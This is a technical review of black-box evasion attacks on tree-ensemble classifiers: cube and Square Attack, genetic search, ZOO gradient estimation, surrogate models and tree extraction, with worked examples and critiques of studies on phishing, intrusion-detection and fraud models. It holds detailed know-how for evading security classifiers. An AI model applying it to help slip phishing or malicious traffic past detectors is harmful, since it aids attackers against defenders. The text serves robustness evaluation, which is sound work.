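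The cube attack fails at every half-width ε on the ensemble with the small adversarial box (3 < x1 ≤ 4 and 2 < x2 ≤ 3), although the point (3.01, 2.5) is adversarial and almost optimal under L-infinity. To succeed, the attack would have to set both features to ε, which would need to be above 3 for tree A and at most 3 for tree B. At a half-width of 3.5, the attacker follows the score to (3.5, 0), and the next upward move in x2 goes past the adversarial box. At 5, the permitted box contains the entire adversarial box, but every point the attacker can test has a total of −3.

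The placement of thresholds may explain much of the difference between the robust and ordinary digit models. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, and ε was 0.3. The robust models that the researchers examined had almost all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where those pixels could not cross them. The ordinary models had many thresholds close to 0 and 1, so raising a black pixel to 0.3 could cross several of them. But the attack may also have missed adversarial examples because it made too few proposals, and the experiments don't separate the two causes.

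An attacker can avoid the problem by also trying values in between. In the ensemble with the small box, a random point from the permitted box of half-width 3.5 is adversarial about once in 98 tries. However, sampling this way makes thresholds near the edge of the range harder to cross. A random value of x1 is above 3 only one time in 14, while the cube attack moves x1 to 3.5 one time in four.

### Square Attack and tabular data

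*Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko, Hein and two colleagues, later introduced a related search for images. Under L-infinity, the attacker starts by raising or lowering pixel values by ε in vertical stripes one pixel wide. At each step, the attacker picks a square at a random position, shifts all its pixel values in a colour channel by 2ε in the same direction, and clips the result to the box. The attacker keeps the new image if the margin falls and stops once the label changes.

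Here p is the share of the image that the square covers, and the attacker halves p at set points during the run. In a 28-by-28 image, a p of 0.5 gives a square of about 20 by 20 pixels, and four halvings reduce it to about 5 by 5. Smaller squares help with the last few crossings because they are less likely to undo earlier progress.

The square perturbations in Square Attack suit convolutional image classifiers, whose filters respond to patches of neighbouring pixels. Table columns usually have no such neighbours. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* applies the attack to XGBoost and random forests with 150 queries and an initial p of 0.5. It finds both vulnerable but doesn't specify how a square maps onto columns.

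An attacker can shift a run of adjacent columns in the same direction. This works well in the two-tree ensemble, where both features have to rise. If tree B instead required x2 to fall, shifting both columns could never complete the attack once one had crossed its threshold, and the attacker would have to change one column at a time. The attacker can also pick random columns and a random direction for each, which is essentially the cube attack with a random starting corner and a shrinking p.

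Tabular data also have rules that images lack. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran Square Attack on XGBoost models for fraud and credit risk. Their data had a column for each category, with a 1 if it applied and a 0 if not. Small shifts in these columns produce impossible records, such as a card that is mostly Visa and partly Mastercard. On one set of online payments, only 3.2% of the altered records met all the rules the researchers had coded. On a set of loans, where the instalment also had to match the amount, interest rate and term, the figure was 24.3%.

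An attacker can repair each proposal before submitting it, for example by recalculating the instalment. Zeng and colleagues tested this with a gradient attack on neural networks. On the loan data, the average number of valid records that changed the prediction rose from 3.7 to 2,071, and to 2,832 when they also kept the features a borrower can't control fixed. They did not try the repairs with Square Attack on trees, although random search could use them just as easily.

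The researchers restored valid categories by setting the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0. With their budget of 0.1, the original category's column never falls below 0.9 and the others never exceed 0.1, so this step always brings back the original category. A search meant to change categories needs a separate move that switches directly from one to another.

Square Attack can also supply training data. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set. On a phishing dataset, XGBoost's accuracy under Square Attack, averaged over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, rose from 0.37 to 0.76, while the random forest's fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

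### Genetic attacks

A genetic attack keeps a population of candidate inputs instead of one. *GenAttack* (2018), which was designed for neural networks, repeats four steps until a candidate gets the target label:

1. Score each candidate by its fitness, which measures how close it is to the target label.
2. Select pairs of parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen.
3. Combine each pair into a child that takes some features from one parent and the rest from the other. This is crossover.
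4. Mutate the child by adding random noise to some of its features.

Crossover can combine progress that two candidates have made separately. In the two-tree ensemble, (3.5, −1) and (0.5, 3) each cross one threshold and have a total of −1. A child that takes x1 from the first and x2 from the second is (3.5, 3), which is adversarial. If each feature is equally likely to come from either parent, crossover produces this child one time in four. Crossover is less reliable when a tree changes its output only for a particular combination of feature values, because mixing two parents can break up the combination.

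Mutation size matters more on trees than on neural networks. GenAttack draws the noise uniformly from ±α·δmax, where δmax is the budget and α sets the mutation range. With a budget of 3.5 and an α of 0.1, no mutation exceeds 0.35. Moving x1 from 0 to above 3 would take at least nine mutations, and the score would stay the same until the last one.

*SAGE-5GC* (2026) uses a mutation that suits trees better. In an attack on anomaly detectors for 5G networks, it replaces some of the features the attacker can change with values drawn from earlier spoofed traffic. On a tree ensemble, a drawn value can cross several thresholds at once. Because training places thresholds between observed values, a drawn value can also land in the middle parts of a feature's range that the cube attack misses.

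A population is also useful when the attacker has several goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain that the fitness function can reward not only misclassification but also a small perturbation or compliance with soft constraints. Different members of the population can represent different trade-offs among these goals.

There is little evidence about what crossover adds on tree ensembles. None of these works compares a genetic attack with the cube attack on the same trees. A fair comparison would have to give both attacks the same number of queries. For example, a genetic attack with a population of 50 uses 2,000 queries in 40 generations, and the cube attack could test 2,000 proposals with that many.

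### Ties

All these searches depend on scores that change as the attacker makes progress. In a two-class forest of 100 voting trees, each vote that switches sides changes the margin by 0.02. A proposal ties, leaving the margin unchanged, if it switches no votes or gains as many as it loses. If each switched vote is equally likely to help or hurt, a proposal that switches ten votes ties about 25% of the time, and one that switches two votes ties 50% of the time.

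In boosted trees, exact ties come mostly from proposals that reach the same leaves as before, but rounding can create many more. If a service gives probabilities to two decimal places, every total below about −5.3 appears as 0.00, so an attacker who raises the total from −9 to −6 sees no change.

The cube attack and Square Attack both reject ties, which are proposals that leave the score unchanged. Suppose the next tree changes its vote only if x3 and x4 both cross a threshold. Moving x3 alone gives a tie, so the attacker discards the move and has to get both features across in one proposal. With the cube attack's default settings, this takes 16 queries on average. An attacker who accepts ties can keep the change in x3 and wait for x4, which reduces the average to eight, even though some later ties undo the change in x3. The two label-only attackers in the two-tree ensemble have the same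 averages, because a tie gives no more information than an unchanged label.

The best rule for ties also depends on how the attacker measures distance. Zhang and colleagues' tree-reading attack often finds several adversarial candidates at the same L-infinity or L1 distance, and it chooses the one with the smallest L2 distance. A rule like this, if applied before the label has changed, would reject the useful move in x3 because that move takes the input farther from the original. An attacker could instead accept all ties until the label changes and then favour the closer input.

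## Why gradient estimates from scores can miss the weakness of boosted trees

An attacker who sees a model's scores can use them to estimate a gradient and follow it. This works almost as well as an attack with full access to the model when the target is a neural network, but it can fail so completely on boosted trees that a fragile model looks robust.

### Estimating one slope at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, designed the best-known attack of this kind for image-recognition networks. The name is short for zeroth-order optimization. The attacker minimizes

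‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x),

where x₀ is the original input and c is a weight. The loss f(x) is the log-probability of the correct class minus the highest log-probability of any other class, with negative values replaced by zero. The first term keeps the input close to the original, and the second pushes it towards another label. The logarithm helps because a well-trained model often gives one class nearly all the probability. In a two-class boosted model it exactly undoes the sigmoid, so f equals the margin until the label changes.

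To estimate the slope of f for feature i, the attacker moves that feature up and down by a small step h:

ĝᵢ = [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in entry i and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments. Each estimate takes two queries, so a full gradient for a 784-pixel image takes 1,568. To make progress sooner, the attacker picks a random batch of features, 128 in the experiments, and adjusts only those before picking the next batch.

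On an MNIST network, the ZOO attack changed the label of every test image with an average L2 perturbation of 1.50, compared with 1.48 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.200 for ZOO and 0.180 for Carlini–Wagner. At 256 queries per iteration, 3,000 iterations of ZOO require 768,000 queries. Chen and colleagues wrote that the method could in principle work on other classifiers with the same kind of output, but they tested only neural networks.

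### The same estimate on two trees

In the two-tree ensemble, f is 3 at the starting point (0, 0), 1 after one threshold crossing and 0 after both. The estimates at the starting point depend entirely on the step:

| Step h | Estimate for x1 | Estimate for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 3.5 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

With the published step of 0.0001, both estimated slopes are exactly zero. The distance term's slope is also zero at the original input, so the attacker has no direction to move in. If x1 were 2.99995, the same step would cross the threshold and the estimate would be −10,000. Its sign would be useful, but its size would reflect only how short the step was.

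The two probes rarely fall on different sides of a threshold. If a feature has 50 thresholds spread evenly over four standard deviations, this happens for only one input in 400. With 48 such features, about 11% of inputs would have at least one nonzero gradient estimate. With a larger step of 0.2 standard deviations, the two probes would typically have five thresholds between them.

A larger step makes the attack more like the random searches on scores, because the attacker tests distant values instead of measuring a local slope. At h = 3.5, both estimates give the right direction. The weight c must also be above 21, because the distance term has a slope of 6 at x1 = 3 and c times 2/7 has to exceed it.

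A step that is too large also fails. In the ensemble with the small adversarial box (3 < x1 ≤ 4 and 2 < x2 ≤ 3), the attacker needs a step size h between 3 and 4 to find the first interval and between 2 and 3 to find the second, so no single value of h works for both features.

Estimating the gradient one feature at a time fails at any step size if the score changes only when two features move together. For example, a tree might test whether x1 is above 3 and, if so, whether x2 is above 2. If its output rises only when both hold, changing either feature alone from (0, 0) leaves the score unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero.

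A zero gradient estimate also does not indicate how far away the nearest adversarial example is. If both thresholds in the two-tree ensemble were at 0.01, the minimal perturbation would shrink from 3.61 to about 0.014, making the model about 250 times as fragile. ZOO with a step of 0.0001 would still return zero for both features and fail in the same way.

### Four security datasets

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarev tested how much this matters on real data. They trained XGBoost models and random forests on four datasets: 10,000 web addresses, some of them for phishing sites; 82,332 records of network traffic from UNSW-NB15; 40,000 flows from NF-ToN-IoT, which covers connected devices; and 20,000 flows from HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted traffic. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacker change each by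 up to 0.3.

The experiments used ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores; Square Attack, which searches at random using scores; and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. This version of ZOO estimates the slope for each feature by slightly increasing its value, instead of trying both an increase and a decrease, then moves the feature according to the sign of the estimate. Trying only an increase makes the attack slightly weaker on trees, because it can't detect a threshold just below the current value.

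The robustness index summarizes each attack in one number, the model's accuracy averaged over ten perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3. Because the average includes accuracy on unchanged inputs, a model with 98% clean accuracy that misclassified every input at the other nine sizes would still score about 0.05. A model whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 98% to zero would score 0.49.

| Dataset (features) | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
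|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing (48) | Forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
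| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, ZOO lowered XGBoost's index to 0.001 below its clean accuracy. Someone who ran only ZOO would conclude that the model was almost immune to changes of this size and more robust than the forest. Square Attack reverses that ranking, with an index of 0.362 for XGBoost and 0.793 for the forest. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost was stable over five random seeds, with means between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four datasets and standard deviations of at most 0.035.

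The forest was sometimes weaker than XGBoost. On UNSW-NB15, it had the lowest index in the study, and its accuracy under Square Attack fell to nearly zero at perturbations above 0.167. HopSkipJump missed this weakness even though it doesn't estimate slopes from scores. It gave the same forest an index of 0.844, higher than ZOO's 0.806. Avoiding ZOO is therefore not enough to avoid a misleading result.

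Rajhans and Khawarev believe ZOO did better against forests because averaging makes a forest's boundaries smoother. But a forest's output is still constant within each cell, so its slope there is zero even after averaging. The number of splits may partly explain the result, since a short step is more likely to cross a threshold when there are more of them. The forests on the first two datasets had up to 4,095 splits per tree, compared with 63 for XGBoost. This can't be the whole explanation, because ZOO did best against the smaller forests on the other two datasets.

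The researchers suggest that ZOO was more effective against the forest on NF-ToN-IoT because that dataset has only 10 features. The HIKARI-2021 result doesn't fit this explanation, since the forest there had 83 features and an even lower index. Their discussion also uses 0.949 for the forest on UNSW-NB15, but the results table has 0.806. Their retraining experiment measured it again at 0.809, which supports the lower figure.

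ZOO did push some inputs across the trees' thresholds. Rajhans and Khawarev measured how far the attack shifted each model's SHAP values, the shares of the prediction credited to each feature. In a tree ensemble, these shift only if some feature crosses a threshold. Their stability index is low if most of the shift already occurs at small perturbations. With their ten perturbation sizes, a steadily growing shift can't give a value below about 0.056. XGBoost scored 0.056 on HIKARI-2021 and 0.068 on UNSW-NB15, while the forests scored 0.140 and 0.142. So ZOO's effect on XGBoost's SHAP values was already close to its full size at the smallest perturbation.

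### More queries with the same step

Rajhans and Khawarev tested whether ZOO had too few queries and found that giving it more did not lower XGBoost's index. They first varied the share of features for which the attacker estimated a slope, from 12% to 100%. On the phishing data, this raised the number of queries per round from 6 to 48, but XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. They then let the attacker re-estimate all the slopes after each move, for 20, 50, 100 or 200 rounds, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. The extra queries helped a little against the forest, whose index fell from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second.

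The result was less clear on UNSW-NB15. Estimating more slopes reduced XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, presumably because some steps crossed thresholds, but the index did not fall steadily with extra rounds. Square Attack reached 0.299, far below 0.852.

Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure on XGBoost is intrinsic to the model's step-shaped output. Their tests show only that ZOO failed at one finite-difference step length, which the paper doesn't give. If a step is too short to cross a threshold, the score difference is zero, and repeating the step 200 times doesn't change that.

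The step length differs between implementations. ZOO in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks, has a default step of 0.0001. The default in Holistic AI's *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* is 0.2, which is 2,000 times as long. On data with a standard deviation of 1, a step of 0.2 is two-thirds of the largest change allowed in the study. Two people could both report that a model withstood ZOO after running effectively different attacks. Testing several step lengths on the same XGBoost models would show how much of the gap between ZOO and Square Attack comes from this setting.

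### Unequal budgets and impossible inputs

The three attacks had different query budgets. For each perturbation size, Square Attack used 150 queries and ZOO used 20(d + 1), where d is the number of features. ZOO therefore used 980 queries on the phishing data, 880 on UNSW-NB15, 220 on NF-ToN-IoT and 1,680 on HIKARI-2021. Because ZOO had more queries than Square Attack on every dataset, its failure on XGBoost is harder to attribute to a small query budget.

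HopSkipJump is harder to judge because it had only eight iterations, with 20 probes each to estimate the direction, compared with at least 100 in the published attack. The researchers also ran it on 120 inputs instead of 300, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.046. The gap of 0.29 between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the phishing XGBoost model is much too large to be noise, but the gap of 0.012 on the phishing forest is too small to distinguish from it.

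Rajhans and Khawarev attribute HopSkipJump's weaker results to the number of features, but this explanation fits only some of the data. On XGBoost, its gap to Square Attack was smaller with 83 features (0.456) than with 43 (0.507). It would be more informative to compare the attacks with equal budgets and enough probes for HopSkipJump to estimate a direction properly.

None of the attacks checked whether the changed inputs could exist. As with the fraud and loan records, some could be impossible, such as a network flow whose packet and byte counts don't match. The limit on the size of changes also rules out some that a real attacker could make. Suppose a feature is 1 for half of the web pages and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is 0.5. A real attacker could change it from 0 to 1, but that is a change of two standard deviations, which exceeds the limit.

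The index could therefore be too high or too low for a real attacker, because some of the successful changes are impossible in practice and some possible changes were left out. It also pools attacks on both classes, although a phisher gains only from making a phishing page look legitimate. Comparing the three attacks is still useful because they all had the same limits on each feature.

### Retraining on Square Attack examples

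If Square Attack finds the weakness, training on its examples might help repair it. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained the phishing and UNSW-NB15 models on Square Attack examples generated at the full budget of 0.3.

Retraining doubled XGBoost's index under Square Attack on the phishing data and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.001. But its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so the retrained model would appear less robust if it were tested only with ZOO. Rajhans and Khawarev think the retrained model has a smoother surface. A simpler possibility is that training on the added examples put the trees' thresholds where ZOO's steps could cross them.

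On UNSW-NB15, retraining nearly doubled the forest's index under Square Attack, from 0.184 to 0.340, but the forest remained easy to evade. Its accuracy was only 32% at a perturbation of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The ZOO and HopSkipJump gains matter more than their size suggests, because the retraining used no examples from those attacks.

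The one failure was the forest on the phishing data, whose index fell by 0.049 under Square Attack and slightly under the other two attacks. The researchers suspect that examples at the full budget were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend tuning the size of the changes. The drop may also be partly noise, since two measurements of the original forest gave 0.793 and 0.769, a difference of about half the drop.

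The cube attack, a close relative of Square Attack, found less than half of the true error in one model that Andriushchenko and Hein had trained against it. Rajhans and Khawarev didn't run an exact solver on their retrained models, so some of the improvement under Square Attack may come from better resistance to that search in particular. Chen and colleagues train robust trees by approximating the worst change an attacker could make each time the training method chooses a split, rather than relying on a fixed set of attack examples.

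### Do step-shaped outputs protect trees?

Some researchers treat the missing gradient as a defence. In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) added XGBoost and LightGBM to a group of models that vote on whether network traffic is malicious. They argue that these two models are "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries" because their outputs are piecewise constant, and that attacks designed for smooth models will often fail on them.

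The first part of the argument is correct, and ZOO's near-total failure on XGBoost is good evidence for it. But that part is only about how an attacker searches, and a model is robust only if no adversarial example exists within the chosen distance. On the phishing data, Square Attack found many adversarial examples within 0.3 standard deviations.

Zaman and Shahzad's tests don't settle the question, because they tested ZOO on a random forest and a one-step gradient attack on a neural network, but neither attack on XGBoost or LightGBM. On one dataset, the undefended forest's score fell from 99.6% on clean data to 79.5% under attack, even though its output is piecewise constant, like that of boosted trees. The full defence scored 84.5% under attack, slightly less than an undefended support vector machine at 86.5%.

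Attackers who rely on gradients can get around the missing slope in tree models by computing gradients on a different model. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) did this with a neural network in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, then gave the resulting inputs to a random forest. The forest was 99.98% accurate on clean data, but changes of 0.01 standard deviations per feature lowered its accuracy by 73 percentage points. The neural network's accuracy stayed at 95.5%. Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's drop to its thresholds, since a tiny change can push an input across one and abruptly alter a tree's output.

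The two papers draw opposite conclusions from the same property of trees, and neither conclusion holds in general. Thresholds make a model fragile only if enough of them lie close to the inputs. The forest of Raj and colleagues may be an extreme case, because its features included an identifier for each flow and a timestamp. If the attacks in the data happened at different times, the trees could separate them by date, and a small shift in the timestamp could change the label.

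In *ZOO*, Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in neural networks, where it is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation retrained a network so that its gradients were of little use to an attacker, but the Carlini–Wagner attack later broke this defence. The gradients of tree ensembles are of little use to an attacker even without such training.

An evaluator can check for this failure with almost no extra work by counting how many of ZOO's slope estimates are exactly zero. If nearly all are zero, the attack has hardly tested the model, and the model's accuracy under ZOO is essentially a second measurement of its clean accuracy.

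## Surrogate models and feature rankings

An attacker who can't get a useful gradient from a tree ensemble can train a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The attacker then uses full access to the surrogate to craft adversarial examples and submits them to the target. An example transfers if it also changes the target's prediction. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of examples misleading the surrogate that also mislead the target.

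By that definition, Raj and colleagues' attack on a random forest is a doubtful case of transfer. They altered the traffic using a neural network's gradients, but the network still classified nearly all of it correctly, so most of the inputs that evaded the forest had not evaded the network. Inputs with random changes of the same size might have evaded the forest too.

An attacker can also train a surrogate on separate data and query the target only at the end. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes this as relying partly on luck. If the surrogate is instead trained on the target's outputs, the attacker can improve the odds by making more queries.

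### Building the training set

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, worked out such an attack for targets that return only labels. They tested it on MNIST digits:

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, in their case 100 images, and query the target for the labels.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. For each image, find the direction in which each pixel would have to move to raise the surrogate's output for the target's label. Move every pixel by 0.1 in that direction.
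4. Query the target for the labels of the new images, add them to the set, and train a new surrogate.
5. After several rounds, compute adversarial examples on the surrogate and submit them to the target.

The set doubles in each round, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. Papernot and colleagues altered only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which by their count cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. They also reversed the direction of the steps every three rounds, which usually made the surrogate imitate the target more closely.

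To measure how close, they counted the test images on which surrogate and target agreed. With a neural network as the surrogate, the percentages were:

| Target | Fixed steps | Reversing steps | Reversing steps, 400 images per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.0 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Logistic regression | 82.2 | 89.2 | 83.3 |
| Support vector machine | 79.7 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8 | 85.7 | 82.5 |
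| Decision tree | 62.8 | 61.1 | 48.6 |

The decision tree was by far the hardest to imitate. Logistic regression did even worse as a surrogate for it, with 34% to 42% agreement. The tree may be harder to imitate because a single tree's prediction can depend on whether one pixel is just above or below a threshold, and a network trained on a few thousand labels is unlikely to learn such details. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's lack of a gradient could explain the gap, but this is less likely because their nearest-neighbour classifier has no gradient either, and the network imitated it well. An ensemble might be easier to imitate because it averages many trees, but they didn't test a forest or a boosted model.

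### A tree or a network as the surrogate

A neural network surrogate gives the attacker gradients, which the method above needs to choose new training inputs. However, its gradient is usually nonzero for nearly every feature, so the attack also changes features that the target ignores.

A surrogate made of trees has the same kind of decision boundaries as the target, and white-box attacks on trees can identify the few thresholds an input must cross to change the surrogate's label. The surrogate has no gradient for choosing new queries, but the attacker can query inputs near its thresholds, where its labels are least certain. If the target returns scores, the attacker can also fit the trees to those scores, which can show progress toward evasion even when the label stays the same.

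Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this kind of retraining on several model types that returned only labels. They didn't try it on decision trees because they expected it to work poorly, since tree training is greedy, meaning that it picks the best split at each node and never revises it. If the surrogate's first split differs from the target's, every split below it has to compensate.

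That objection matters most to someone who wants an exact copy of the model. An evasion attacker needs the surrogate to be accurate only in the region between the original input and the nearest adversarial examples.

### Close agreement with the wrong thresholds

A surrogate can agree with the target on most labels even when no minimal adversarial example transfers. Suppose the target is the two-tree ensemble, which returns "positive" when x1 is above 3 and x2 is above 2. The surrogate has the same form, but its thresholds are 2.8 and 1.9 because training placed them midway between the nearest labelled inputs. On inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both features, the two models agree 97.7% of the time.

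From (0, 0), the surrogate's nearest adversarial example is just past (2.8, 1.9), where the target still returns "negative", so even an optimal attack on the surrogate fails against the target. If each of the surrogate's thresholds is independently equally likely to be too low or too high, an example that must cross k of them by the smallest possible amount transfers with probability 2^(−k), or about 1 in 1,000 for ten thresholds.

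The surrogate's answer is much more useful as a direction to test than as a finished input. Moving 10% farther along the same ray leads to (3.08, 2.09), which is adversarial and only 3% farther from the original than the true minimum. A binary search along the ray then finds the target's boundary at a distance of 3.63, compared with the minimum of 3.61.

Dyrmishi and colleagues call an attack hybrid if it refines a surrogate's examples by querying the target. On trees, the refinement can start by moving an example modestly past every threshold it must cross in the surrogate. Moving it too far can also fail. In the ensemble with the small adversarial box (3 < x1 ≤ 4 and 2 < x2 ≤ 3), moving 50% farther along the ray overshoots the box.

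### Transfer into and out of trees

Papernot and colleagues also measured transfer between models trained on the same 50,000 MNIST images. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples they computed on a logistic regression model. Across all source models, the tree's misclassification rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29%, the highest range of any target. The neural network was the most resistant, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%.

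These rates don't measure the imitation attack, because both models learned from the true labels of a large shared dataset. The attack on logistic regression also made large changes, moving each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, enough to cross any threshold close to the pixel's value. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the tree's error came from the surrogate's gradient, but the paper doesn't include one.

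Testing transfer from trees to other models required a way to attack a tree. The method used starts at the leaf an input reaches, climbs towards the root until another branch contains a leaf of a different class, and changes the features tested on the way to that leaf. This alters few pixels, and the method had no setting for making the change larger. The average L1 change was 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the examples computed on the other models. A lower transfer rate from trees could therefore reflect the smaller changes as much as the type of surrogate.

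Another experiment used five trees, each trained on a different 10,000 images. Adversarial examples transferred less reliably between these trees than between logistic regression models, where the transfer rate was above 94%. This is consistent with each example stopping just past a threshold that the other trees place elsewhere.

The full attack trains a surrogate on the target's labels. With a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, its examples evaded models on two commercial services, Amazon's 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression and Google did not disclose what kind it used, so neither result is evidence about tree ensembles.

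### Features with two values

The mismatch between thresholds disappears when every feature is 0 or 1, as in a spam filter that records which words a message contains. Any threshold between 0 and 1 has the same effect, so the surrogate only needs to learn which features matter and how they combine. Random forests on discrete features can be easier to evade than support vector machines, whether the attacker can read the model or see only its decisions, so combining many trees does not guarantee robustness.

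A surrogate can help the attacker by ranking the features. Suppose a filter uses 100 words and the attacker has to change three of them to alter the label. There are 161,700 possible sets of three, but if the surrogate ranks the right words in its top ten, only 120 sets remain. The attacker can also flip words in ranked order until the label changes, which takes at most ten queries if the extra flips don't prevent the change. Undoing each flip in turn then shows which ones were unnecessary.

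A rough ranking is enough as long as it accounts for combinations of words, because a word that has no effect alone may be essential together with another.

### Reading a tree through its answers

An attacker can also try to recover the target's actual thresholds instead of training a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues did this for single decision trees on BigML, a service that returned a confidence value with each label. Different leaves usually had different confidence values, so the attack used the label and confidence together to identify each leaf.

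The attacker starts with any input and varies one feature at a time across its range. If the leaf names at the two ends differ, a binary search locates a threshold between them. In the paper's example, a feature called Size runs from 0 to 100, and the search finds changes at 40 and 60. The attacker now knows that an input must have a Size above 40 and at most 60 to reach the current leaf. Inputs from the neighbouring intervals lead to new leaves, and the attacker repeats the procedure until no unvisited leaves remain.

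The method recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,722 queries. A tree with 318 leaves took 101,057 queries. BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the output of the node where a missing value stopped the traversal. This let the attacker reconstruct the tree from the root down, which reduced the query counts to 1,150 and 29,609.

Leaves that share a name cause errors because the search can miss a threshold between them. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct names, and when the attack used no incomplete inputs, the copy matched the tree's output on 92.45% of test inputs. Rounding the confidence values to three or four decimal places undermined the attack on most of the classification trees.

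*TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) reran this attack using predictions without confidence values. On eight classification trees, the copies agreed with the originals on 54% to 95% of inputs. The 54% was for a two-class diabetes tree, where guessing would do almost as well.

Sander and colleagues point out that attacks based on predictions can't recover the individual trees in an ensemble, because the model returns only a vote or an average. Their own attack relies on observing the processor's branching decisions, which requires far more access than querying the model. Tramèr and colleagues had also suspected that ensembles would resist extraction and allow only coarse copies, though they expected evasion to remain possible.

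An attacker doesn't need to know which tree a threshold belongs to. In the two-tree ensemble, raising x1 from 0 to 10 with x2 at 0 raises the total from −3 to −1. An attacker who sees the total can then locate the threshold at 3 to within 0.001 by halving the x1 range 14 times. The same search on x2 finds the threshold at 2. If the attacker assumes that the two effects are additive, about 30 queries are enough to predict the adversarial corner without testing it.

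An attacker who sees only labels can do the same by starting from an adversarial input such as (4, 4) and moving one feature at a time back towards its original value until the label changes.

Thresholds are harder to recover from deeper trees because a feature's effect depends on the values of other features, so thresholds found along one line through the feature space may not apply along the next. But the attacker may need to know only part of the decision boundary around one input.

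### Where do the SHAP values come from?

Kazoom and colleagues rank features for their label-only attack using SHAP values instead of a surrogate, but they do not explain how the attacker obtains these values.

SHAP compares an input with a baseline, which is usually a row or an average of several rows from the data. It switches the features from the baseline's values to the input's values one by one and records how much the model's output changes with each switch. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

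For the input (0, 0) in the two-tree ensemble, with (4, 1) as the baseline, switching x1 from 4 to 0 lowers the total from −1 to −3, and switching x2 from 1 to 0 changes nothing. The SHAP values are therefore −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, which correctly identifies x1 as a feature that matters. An attacker who sees only labels gets "negative" for all four combinations, so both SHAP values computed from the labels are zero and the features can't be ranked. With (4, 4) as the baseline, the attacker can tell from the labels that both features matter, but must already have an adversarial example.

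In their appendix, Kazoom and colleagues write the SHAP values as parts of the model's numerical output and describe the attack as reducing a margin between classes. That suggests they used scores or the model itself. An attacker has three options:

- Read the trees, which allows a fast exact calculation but makes this a white-box attack.
- Query the target for every combination, and count those queries.
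- Compute the values on a surrogate, and accept that its ranking may differ from the target's.

The second option can use more queries than the rest of the attack. On the forest cover type dataset, which has 54 features, switching the features one at a time in a single order takes 54 queries, not counting the original input. Twenty orders take 1,080, more than HopSkipJump uses in its first five iterations. The Balance-Scale dataset has four features and so only 16 combinations per baseline, but averaging over 100 baseline rows could take up to 1,600 queries.

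The attacker also can't tell from the ranking which way to move a feature. Kazoom and colleagues give a formula that adds 0.1 to the top-ranked feature or subtracts 0.1 from it, depending on the sign of its SHAP value. Suppose tree A returned +1 for x1 below −3 instead of above 3, and the baseline were (−4, 1). The SHAP value of x1 would still be −2, so the formula would give the same step, but the attacker would have to move x1 the other way.

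### What the success rates leave out

The success rates on XGBoost range from 95.84% to 100%, but they are reported without query counts or perturbation sizes. On the credit card approval and forest cover data, the average number of iterations equals the maximum of 10, so every input used all 10.

Kazoom and colleagues did not run HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT on their models. Their comparison table includes success rates taken from two earlier papers on credit data, such as 32.37% for a black-box attack on a decision tree, but those attacks targeted different models under different limits.

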